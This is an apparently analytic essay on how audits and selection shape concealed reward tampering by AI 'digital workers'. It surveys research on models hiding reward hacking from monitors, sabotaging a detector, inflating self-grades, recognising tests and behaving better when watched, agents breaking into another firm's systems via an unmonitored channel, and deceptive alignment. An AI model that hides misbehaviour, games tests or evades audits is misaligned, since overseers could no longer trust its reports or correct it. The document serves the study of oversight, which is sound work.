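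If the signals were perfect and free to read, honest people would work only with each other and the dishonest would die out. When the signals are unreliable and reading them costs 0.25, neither type disappears. If almost everyone is dishonest, the honest people with the clearest signals pay to find each other and do better than the rest. If more than 87.5 per cent of people are honest, reading the signals costs more than it saves, so nobody reads them and the dishonest prosper. In this example, the population settles between 48 and 62.5 per cent honest. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* concludes that a society will contain more dishonest people the more it costs to judge character.

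The economist David Friedman makes a similar argument about hiring. An employer loses whatever a dishonest worker steals, plus the cost of watching the worker, so it has a reason to pay extra for honesty. But Friedman points out in *The Rational Bully* that if every worker were honest, employers would have no reason to check, and a moderately good liar could collect the extra pay and steal as well. Friedman also explains why lying is hard. Liars have to think as themselves to decide what to do, and as the people they pretend to be to give the right impression. This slows them down, just as extra calculations slow a computer. A digital worker would literally have to run extra calculations, and the slowdown would be part of c.

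Inspection games model the same problem between an inspector and somebody who may break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to work on arms control in the 1960s, which later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. In the simplest version, neither side can settle on always doing the same thing, because if nobody broke the rule the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the other side would then gain by breaking the rule.

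*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes an equilibrium in which the rate of violations equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a violator. The rate of inspections equals the violator's gain divided by the penalty. A harsher penalty therefore reduces inspections but does not change the rate of violations. Both violations and inspections also continue in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), where inspections sometimes miss a violation.

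The political scientist James Fearon applies this reasoning to people who pass themselves off as members of another group, such as teenagers with fake identity cards. When the inspector checks some people but not all, Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, finds that the share of impostors among those who claim to be genuine is

cost of a check / (loss from a missed impostor × chance that a check catches one).

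Suppose an audit costs an employer $3 per worker, and each uncaught tamperer costs it $300. If the audit always catches tamperers, it is worth holding once they exceed 1 per cent of the workforce. If it catches half of them, the threshold rises to 2 per cent, and if it catches one in twenty, to 20 per cent. Hiding therefore makes each audit less likely to catch tamperers and also gives the employer less reason to hold audits. Milder tampering also raises the threshold, because the employer loses less to each tamperer. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* attributes a related point to Frank, that evolution will invest more in detecting cheats the more harm they do.

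The employer may also misjudge the threshold, because a worker that successfully hides its tampering usually leaves no trace. Suppose an audit catches five hiders among 1,000 workers. An employer that believes it catches half of all hiders will conclude there were ten, but if it catches one in twenty, there were about a hundred. Fearon thinks people tend to overestimate how well they detect impostors and so check too rarely.

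These models only partly fit digital workers. Frank's cheats and the violators in an inspection game gain from what they do. A worker that wants more reward also gains from tampering, so if it can judge how likely an audit is, it may choose as a violator in an inspection game would. But its tampering doesn't bring its lineage extra copies. Even without audits, selection on output would still limit any tampering that lowers output.

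Suppose the values are the same as before, but the employer saves money by auditing a random tenth of its workers each round instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of untampered workers start concealed tampering each round, the long-run share of concealed tamperers rises from 14 per cent with full auditing to about 30 per cent. If they start open tampering instead, the share of open tamperers rises from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. Hiders would still get more copies than open tamperers unless the employer audited fewer than about one worker in 83 per round. Occasional audits could therefore favour hiding over open tampering while leaving a good deal of both.

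One remedy is to set an inspection rate in advance and keep to it. Avenhaus and colleagues describe inspection games in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Fearon shows that an inspector who would otherwise check only some people does better by committing to check everyone, provided the commitment itself is not much of a burden. The commitment is necessary because the checks deter so many impostors that the inspector would then prefer to stop checking. Fearon suggests that a shop might make it a policy to check every customer's identity card for this reason, since an assistant who decides case by case will often let people through. An employer of digital workers would also be tempted to stop, because an audit that keeps tampering rare will find nothing wrong with most workers.

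## What penalties for visible cheating have done to trained AI systems

AI developers already penalise cheating, but they do it when training models rather than when choosing which ones to copy. Nearly all the evidence is about reward hacking, often on programming tasks. A model that fools its grader in training gains reward directly, whereas a digital worker that tampers with its own reward signal usually gains no extra copies. Penalties in these experiments therefore have to overcome stronger pressure to cheat than most audits of digital workers would.

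### How models came to hide their cheating

At least one language model hid its cheating before anyone had penalised it for cheating. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on milder kinds of cheating and then put it in a setting where it could edit the code that computed its own reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the edit in 7 of those 45.

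In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, on programming tasks. A second model read this thinking, and the first model lost reward whenever the second flagged cheating. According to Hochberg, the result depended on how long the training lasted. After limited training, the penalised model was more capable and better aligned, so a developer who stopped then would have had good reason to think the penalty worked. After prolonged training, the model still cheated, but its written thinking no longer revealed that it intended to.

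Google accidentally produced a similar effect when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent rarer, while solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

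If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted the terms would have thought the problem had more than halved.

In a comparable run, Google removed the reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run because of the penalty, although two small runs are too few to estimate how large the effect would be in other models.

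A model's reasoning may come to conceal reward hacking even when the penalty does not depend on that reasoning. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites an experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues that based the penalty only on a model's final actions. The model's reasoning still came to conceal the hacking, and the concealment carried over to tasks it had not seen in training.

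According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the training reward unchanged even when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, to avoid selecting for concealment. This keeps the monitors informative, but training still rewards the misbehaviour they catch.

### Penalties that removed the cheating

Penalties worked in other experiments. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let models learn to cheat in programming environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The models became misaligned well beyond programming. When the researchers asked the main model to write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the detector in 12 per cent of trials. Penalising the hacks during training prevented both the hacking and the wider misalignment, though Hochberg points out that these hacks were blatant and easy to detect.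 After standard safety training on chat-like prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when they worked as agents.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a similar success with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had learned a hack from examples in its earlier training. With a flat penalty for each detected hack, the model's true performance recovered and kept improving. Removing the hacked examples before that earlier training also worked. Hacking stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, and the true reward settled at about 0.78. But each remedy needed some access to the true reward or some knowledge of whether the model had hacked, and an employer with that information would have little need for an audit.

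*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) compares more and less accurate lie detectors. Hochberg reports that with a less accurate detector, models learned to evade it and deceived in over 85 per cent of their responses. They became honest with either a more accurate detector or stronger regularisation, which is a deduction for drifting from the original model. This fits the condition in Hochberg's equations that a penalty removes cheating only if the monitor misses little of it.

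A developer can also keep revising the penalties during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces a method that detects new bad habits as they emerge and adds penalties for them. The researchers trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, using a reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. Without the penalties, habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses and even to the models' reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The penalties suppressed these habits and improved the responses.

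The opposite happened in Google's run, where a penalty on the reasoning stopped the model from mentioning its shortcuts but not from taking them. The difference may be that a formulaic writing style is hard to hide from a reader who keeps looking for it, whereas a programming shortcut works just as well if the model never mentions it. The method can act on a habit only once the habit shows in what the model writes, which limits its use against concealed tampering.

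### What 266 training runs show

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), in which Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues trained models to write code. They rewarded a model for passing one visible test and withheld the other tests, so it could earn reward with code that passed the visible test but didn't work. To discourage this, they used probes, simple classifiers that score a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and lowered the reward according to that score. They varied the strength of this penalty and the amount of regularisation.

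Hochberg reanalysed 266 of these runs, which used the models Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared them with 29 runs that had no penalty. For each run he subtracted the percentage of answers that passed all the tests from the percentage that passed the visible test. Taufeeque and colleagues classed a model as deceptive if this gap exceeded 30 percentage points.

| Strength of penalty | Runs | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
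|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 22 (76%) | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 58 (67%) | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 53 (59%) | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 39 (43%) | 13 (14%) |

Large gaps were much rarer under stronger penalties. If penalties mainly taught models to hide their cheating, one would have expected large gaps to become more common. The gap is an imperfect measure, because honest mistakes can widen it and a model that fails every test has no gap. The penalty applied from the start of each run, so these results don't show what it would do to a model that already cheats openly.

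Hochberg then considered a developer who chooses among the finished models by their probe scores, which is much closer to a copying decision than training is. A score of 0.1 or less counted as a pass, and 119 of the 266 models passed. Of these, 75 (63 per cent) had gaps above 10 points, compared with 56 per cent of all 266, so the developer would have done slightly better by choosing at random.

A second check helped somewhat. It applied the same probe to the internal activity of the original, untrained model as it read the same text. Only 67 models passed both checks. Of these, 33 still had gaps above 10 points, and 19 had gaps of at least 72.5 points.

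The pass mark was part of the problem. The most strongly regularised models all had small gaps, but many scored above the 0.1 pass mark, so the checks rejected some of the best candidates. Hochberg also set separate pass marks for each model and probe, based on the scores of those strongly regularised runs, and applied them to the other 212 models. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 42 per cent of the 212, in 44 per cent of those that passed the first check, and in 21 per cent of those that passed both. Even with better pass marks, the first check did not lower the rate by itself, but adding the second halved it.

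A low score doesn't prove that a model learned to evade the probe. In 18 runs with no penalty and weak regularisation, the trained model always scored lower than the original model on the same text, by a median of 0.41. Training alone had changed the models' internal activity in a way that made the probe less sensitive. An employer might have the same trouble after training a probe on one saved state and using it on workers that had since learned a great deal, even if none of them was hiding anything. Stronger regularisation seems to have protected against this. Among models that passed both checks, 33 with weak regularisation had large gaps, compared with none of the 27 with stronger regularisation.

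### Models that set their own reward

Of these experiments, Africa and Ting's is the closest to tampering with one's own reward. In two of its conditions, the models graded their own answers in the same way, but the grade set the reward in only one. Any difference between the two must therefore come from control over the reward, not from self-grading.

When the grade set the reward, it exceeded the external score by about 0.92 on news summaries but only by about 0.20 when the model judged whether film reviews were positive. Africa and Ting suggest that a model is more likely to choose a guaranteed reward when the score for honest work is uncertain. A simpler explanation is that grades can't exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80 per cent of reviews correctly can't inflate its grade by more than 0.20. The summaries left far more room for inflation because their external scores were low.

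When the grade did not affect the reward, the inflation on reviews and arithmetic roughly disappeared or became negative, but the models still overrated their summaries. This change resembles the repair in Hochberg's model, which makes cheating worthless whether or not anyone detects it. But Africa and Ting trained separate models under each condition, so they did not test whether such a repair would work on a model that had already learned to inflate its grades.

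Africa and Ting did not penalise inflated grades, so the models had no reason to hide them. The experiment shows how readily open tampering can develop, but it provides no evidence about concealment. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades to influence deployment decisions, even if the grades don't affect their reward. A digital worker would have a similar incentive if its employer consulted its self-assessments before ordering copies.

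### Agents that learn cheating from each other

The earlier calculations treated u, the share of untampered workers that start tampering in each round, as fixed. Vaid's experiments suggest that u could rise as tampering becomes more common. In 17 preregistered experiments, about 20,000 AI agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model, worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents could accept the failure or report the test, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it.

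Only 7 per cent of agents broke the rule when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33 per cent did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Once an agent had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, it cheated 94 per cent of the time.

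Catching a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had received a penalty. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly by signalling that cheating is permitted and partly by showing how to do it. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

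An early warning from an honest agent had a larger effect. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it showed that the system had. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Tampering could spread by imitation faster than selection on output removes it. Suppose the employer saves workers' current states and makes later copies from them, and an untampered worker's chance of starting to tamper in each round is b times the share of the workforce that already tampers. Tamperers disappear if b is smaller than s, the share of output lost through tampering, but eventually take over if b is larger, even if no worker starts tampering independently. With b at 5 per cent and s at 2 per cent, tamperers would grow from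 1 per cent of the workforce to half in about 155 rounds.

Vaid's results also suggest how an employer could prevent this. Among agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, against 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect depended on the agent's memory of the conversation. An employer would therefore erase most of it by starting each copy from a state saved before the worker saw a colleague cheat. Copies saved afterwards would carry the effect with them.

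Imitation should also favour open tampering over concealed tampering, because workers can't copy what they don't notice. Imitation may also be weaker where honest work can succeed. Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent of agents over three rounds on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so we can't use these figures to estimate b for workers that could edit their own rewards.

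### Creating hiding and choosing it

Some of this evidence applies only partly to copying decisions, because training, unlike copying, can create new behaviour. Hochberg notes that genetic mutations arise regardless of what selection favours, whereas reinforcement learning pushes behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. If a model sometimes takes a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning and escapes a penalty, the next training update makes that omission more likely. Further training can then produce forms of hiding that were absent at the start.

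Suppose an employer starts 32,768 copies of one saved state and, as in Denison and colleagues' experiment, 45 tamper and 7 of those also hide the tampering. The employer deletes the 38 that don't hide it and makes the next batch from the same saved state. About 45 of the new copies will tamper and about 7 will hide it, because the saved state hasn't changed. If the employer instead used the same results to train the worker, withholding reward from the 38 but not the 7, it would teach the worker to hide tampering.

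An employer that chooses among different saved states can favour hiding only if at least one of them already has a lasting disposition to hide. Denison and colleagues' model hid its tampering at a rate of one in 4,681. If saved states had the disposition at the same rate, the chance of finding at least one would be about 19 per cent among 1,000 candidates and 88 per cent among 10,000. Training could start from much rarer behaviour, although Hochberg's simulations suggest that it might then take a long time.

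Existing models sometimes try to hide things even when no penalty has taught them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while looking for solutions to a security test. They wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit the records of their work. According to Hochberg, they disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the records investigators examined, although OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors read. He adds that the incident doesn't show that training against a monitor had selected for concealment. It does suggest that some descendants of such models might hide things, and that employers choosing among them could select for this.

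The distinction also depends on what sellers do with audit results. Suppose an employer rejects a saved state and tells the seller which copies failed and why. The seller could withdraw that state and offer another, or train the rejected worker until it passes. The employer would see a pass in both cases, but replacing the state only selects among existing workers, while retraining turns the audit into a training penalty that may teach the next version to hide its cheating.

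## Workers that behave differently when inspected

A seller that retrains workers until they pass an audit may end up with workers that tamper only when nobody is auditing them. A worker tampers conditionally if it can tamper, something in its mind responds to signs of an inspection, and it abstains when that response is strong enough. It might abstain because it plans to deceive its auditors, but it could also abstain without any motive, for example because only long, dull batches of invoices set off its habit of tampering and staged tests never contain them.

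How often a staged test flags such a worker depends on q, the chance that the worker recognises the test. A worker that recognises it behaves like an untampered one, and the test flags it with probability f. A worker that doesn't recognise it behaves like an open tamperer. The overall chance of a flag is therefore

d_K = qf + (1 − q)d_O.

Suppose the test flags 90 per cent of open tamperers and 1 per cent of untampered workers. It then flags about 46 per cent of conditional tamperers that recognise half of all tests, and about 5 per cent of those that recognise 95 per cent of tests. It flags those that recognise every test at the same 1 per cent rate as untampered workers.

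### Digital organisms that stopped replicating

Conditional behaviour has evolved in programs far too simple to plan. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised them. One account is from Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Organisms that perform certain tasks run their code faster, and so replicate faster.

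Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the added effect of the tasks. He therefore tried to prevent replication from getting faster. Each time an organism mutated, his system paused the run and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and returned the others to the population.

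Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so the test recorded no improvement. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now used the random inputs to vary whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster.

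A rough calculation shows how selection could favour organisms that risk deletion in this way. Suppose performing a task half the time makes an organism replicate 10 per cent faster on average. The test deletes half of these mutants, but the survivors' descendants face no new test until they mutate again. After eight generations, there would be 0.5 × 1.1⁸, or about 1.07, times as many descendants as if all the original mutants had survived and replicated at the normal rate.

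Ofria finally solved the problem when he stopped relying on the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage in the real environment and immediately deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Mutations produced some programs that halted when given the test inputs, and the test deleted their rivals. No program intended to deceive Ofria or knew that a test existed. Hochberg compares this selection to the immune system, which kills tumour cells that carry markers it recognises and so can favour those it doesn't recognise. Ofria's account shows that blind selection can produce conditional behaviour, but not how readily, because it gives no figures for how long the evasion took to evolve.

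Randomising the test worked in another case that Lehman and colleagues describe. Simulated animals were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat, but the experimenters always alternated food and poison, so the animals evolved to eat every other object without looking at it. Shuffling the order solved the problem because the animals were exploiting only the order. Ofria's organisms, however, could also behave randomly themselves.

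Ofria's organisms had more to gain from hiding than most digital workers would. He was deleting fast replicators, so an organism that hid its speed left more descendants than one that was slow, whereas reward tampering usually brings no extra copies. His case therefore more closely resembles tampering that raises measured output, such as removing the pain of making mistakes. His remedy worked because he could observe replication speed directly. To do the same, an employer would have to track each lineage's reward signal as well as its output.

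### Why more tests may not settle the question

Baum and colleagues call behaviour "scored" if it has consequences, such as a change in training, a test result or a decision about deployment. For a digital worker, an employer's decision about whether to copy it would be one such consequence. Baum and colleagues argue that no amount of scored behaviour can show whether a system always follows a rule or follows it only when somebody is checking.

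One example is an email agent with a rule against disclosing private messages. An unconditional agent never forwards any, while a conditional agent forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation, but only when nobody is reviewing its traffic. If the conditional agent behaves properly whenever it is scored, both agents produce the same scored record, so any score or training update based on that record will be the same for both. Further tests don't help, because the agents differ only in unscored work, and the conditional agent would behave properly on that work too if it were scored.

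The argument holds logically even if every piece of work is scored. It becomes a practical problem if some work goes unscored and agents can tell better than chance which work is scored. Some work is likely to go unscored because scoring everything is expensive and developers sell autonomous agents as needing little supervision. If agents couldn't tell which work is scored, they couldn't confine their violations to unscored work.

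Baum and colleagues expect repeated correction to make conditional behaviour more common, and they do not assume that the agent has a hidden goal. When a developer finds a failure and adds it to the tests, the agent gets another example of what a scored situation looks like.

The argument applies less well to digital workers, because an employer can count output all the time. Suppose a bookkeeper tampers for nine-tenths of its working time, abstains for the rest, and loses 2 per cent of its output while tampering. It passes every staged test, but its total output is 1.8 per cent lower than an honest colleague's. If the employer copies workers in proportion to output, such bookkeepers would fall from half the workforce to 1 per cent in about 253 rounds, provided no new ones appeared. The two kinds of worker are indistinguishable only if tampering doesn't reduce output, or if the employer ignores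 the difference, as it might under a quota.

### How well current models recognise tests

Good evidence supports the assumption that agents can recognise scored work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a model would score a randomly chosen test transcript above a randomly chosen one from real use, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

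These figures measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming the models answered honestly. Recognition may be easier when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues build on, found a score of up to 0.95 in such settings.

Even at 0.95, a conditional tamperer can recognise nearly every test only by treating anything slightly suspicious as one, so it would also abstain from tampering during much of its real work. The table shows how much of its real work this affects, assuming that a worker's suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread in tests and in real work.

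| Recognition score | Real work treated as a test, to recognise 80% of tests | To recognise 95% | To recognise 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 44% | 74% | 91% |
| 0.89 | 19% | 46% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 25% | 50% |

At a score of 0.89, a worker must limit its tampering to about half of its real work if it is to recognise 95 per cent of tests. It could tamper more if it accepted missing more tests, but then it would be caught more often. Staged tests therefore limit a conditional tamperer even when they fail to expose it, though less so as it gets better at recognising them.

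Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found mentions of being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

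A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks at internal activity as well. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures don't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether for better or worse.

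### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it are separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues in which the two varied independently. It also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. A worker could therefore be very good at spotting audits and still tamper during them.

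This may be changing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one line to the instructions to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single environment and a few days' work. It also doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 would notice a test without being told.

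Awareness of being tested might also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model sometimes attacked targets outside the challenge, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. The institute doesn't yet know whether this influenced the attacks. If it did, the model would look more dangerous in the test than it is in real use. Similarly, a digital worker might tamper in a staged test because it believes nothing there matters.

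These effects make it harder to interpret a 2025 experiment in which Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to scheme. Baum and colleagues report that the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent across 26 tests unlike those used in training. Over the same training, the model went from stating that it was in a test in 2.3 per cent of cases to 4.5 per cent. Schoen and colleagues also found evidence that being aware of a test made the model act covertly less often, and being unaware made it do so more often. Baum and colleagues conclude that some of the improvement may have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

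However, stated awareness alone can't explain most of the drop in covert actions. Even if every case of stated awareness after training would otherwise have been a covert action, the rate would have been only 4.9 per cent, assuming both figures come from the same tests. Unstated awareness could explain more, but the model's written reasoning can't show how common it was.

### Disguised tests and random checks of real work

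An obvious response is to make tests look like real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce a new final turn for each while another model simulated the tool responses. A judge model asked to pick the real version from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time. If the simulations had been indistinguishable from real work, it would have been wrong half the time.

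GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6 per cent of these simulated tasks, far below its rate in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original work was 0.76 per cent, but several models had produced that work, so the two rates are hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether stated awareness of testing had made GPT-6 Astra look better than it was, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and the reduction was then about 57 per cent. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on stated awareness, though unstated awareness could still have contributed.

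Baum and colleagues reply that disguised tests are still scored. A conditional agent has to behave well in more situations, but it can learn whatever cues still separate scored work from unscored work. They argue that this holds however many disguises are added. Disguised tests therefore can't prove that a worker is honest everywhere, but it doesn't follow that a usable cue will always remain. As the cues get weaker, a conditional tamperer has to tamper less or get caught more often, and the employer benefits either way.

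Random audits of real work are harder for a conditional tamperer to evade. Baum and colleagues argue that once an employer uses logged work for scoring, whatever marks the work as logged becomes a cue. But if the employer records every session and later chooses at random which ones to inspect, nothing in a session can reveal whether the employer will choose it. The worker can know only how often audits happen, so it will tamper about as often in the inspected sessions as in the others. If it tampers in 20 per cent of all sessions and the inspector catches half the cases among those it inspects, the inspector will flag about 10 per cent of inspected sessions.

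Baum and colleagues warn that preventing agents from telling when they are scored makes safety depend on the agents being incapable. Under random audits, however, a worker would have to predict a random draw that has not happened yet, which no amount of intelligence would help it do. Random audits therefore avoid this problem for anything that the recording captures. They also resemble Ofria's final remedy, since both measure behaviour in the real environment instead of in a separate test.

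The weak point in auditing digital workers is the recording. Baum and colleagues note that an agent can partly control what others observe, because it chooses its tools and channels and can sometimes interfere with oversight. They point to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents coordinated through an unmonitored message board they had improvised. A digital worker might likewise edit the record of its own reward, or tamper with its reward off shift, when the employer records nothing. Repeated audits would then favour lineages that hide their tampering over those whose tampering is recorded.

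### Internal readings, simplicity and locks

An employer could also read a worker's internal state to find out what it would do if it believed nobody was watching. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An employer might likewise suppress a worker's suspicion that it is being tested before offering it a chance to tamper.

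Baum and colleagues raise two objections to internal readings of any kind. First, if researchers check a reading against observed behaviour, it has the same blind spots as their observations. They can instead check it on models deliberately made conditional, as Hua and colleagues did, but they must then assume that it also works on models that became conditional by themselves. Selection might have favoured the ones that are hardest to read. Second, if a developer trains a model to produce good readings, the reading becomes another test for the model to pass.

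These replies are strongest against attempts to read a worker's intentions. If an auditor can read the reward signal during real work, and the worker can't falsify the reading, the auditor doesn't need to know why the worker tampers or whether it recognises tests.

Another possibility is that honest behaviour is easier to learn. A worker that never tampers doesn't need to track whether anyone is inspecting it, so a learning process biased towards simple solutions might produce workers that behave honestly whether or not they are inspected. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a trained model already adapts its behaviour to context, and a learning process might reuse that ability. They don't say which tendency is stronger, because they think behavioural tests can't certify unconditional compliance either way.

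The strength of any bias towards simple solutions affects how many of an employer's workers start out as conditional tamperers, which tamper only when they aren't being inspected. Ofria's organisms left more descendants by halting only during a test, which hid their speed, even though this took a more complicated program than always being slow. Where tampering brings no extra copies, selection doesn't favour the more complicated behaviour, and a bias towards simple solutions could keep conditional tampering rare. The bias might do less to prevent it in brain emulations, because people already know how to behave differently in front of an inspector.

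Baum and colleagues propose making the forbidden action impossible, so that it no longer matters whether the agent thinks it is being watched. For example, an employer could keep a worker's reward settings on hardware that the worker can't reach. Baum and colleagues warn against using another trained model as the guard, because a capable agent could learn its weaknesses, and they recommend rules that engineers can formally verify. Because containment reduces performance, they expect competing firms to cut such protections first, so they want governments to require them. Even if a worker couldn't change its reward settings, it could still feed false inputs to its reward function, as an agent with a delusion box does, unless the employer protected the inputs too.

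## How far the analogy with deceptive alignment goes

Ofria's organisms halted during tests without wanting anything. AI safety researchers have written more about the deliberate version, in which an AI behaves well during training because doing so will help it pursue a different goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this deceptive alignment. It describes a hypothetical AI that has acquired a goal its trainers did not intend and has learned that training will modify it if it scores badly. Modification might make it abandon that goal, so it can best serve the goal by acting as if it shared the trainers' goal. The paper treats this as a case of the adversarial Goodhart effect, with the AI as the adversary.

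Their example is a robot on a grid of nine squares. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. A robot that knows all this will go to A until training ends.

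A digital worker could face a similar choice. Suppose a bookkeeper works five shifts, and the employer audits it after each of the first two. If an audit flags it, the employer restores it to an untampered state and locks its settings. A bookkeeper that waits until the audits are over gets three shifts of tampered reward. One that tampers openly from the start and has a 90 per cent chance of being flagged at each audit averages about 1.1 shifts. One that hides its tampering from the start and has a 5 per cent chance of being flagged averages about 4.7. The robot had to give up corner B during training because its trainers could see where it went, but the worker's reward is internal, so it doesn't have to wait if it can hide its tampering.

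### The three conditions

Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions for deceptive alignment. First, the AI must have a goal that extends beyond the next modification. Without one, it has no reason to influence what the modification does, and will pursue its goal immediately. They don't know when training would produce such goals, but think it most likely when a task requires planning across episodes, the stretches of work that are scored separately in training. The corresponding digital worker wants its tampered reward to continue after the next inspection. An emulation would probably care about its future from the start, because the person it was copied from cared about theirs.

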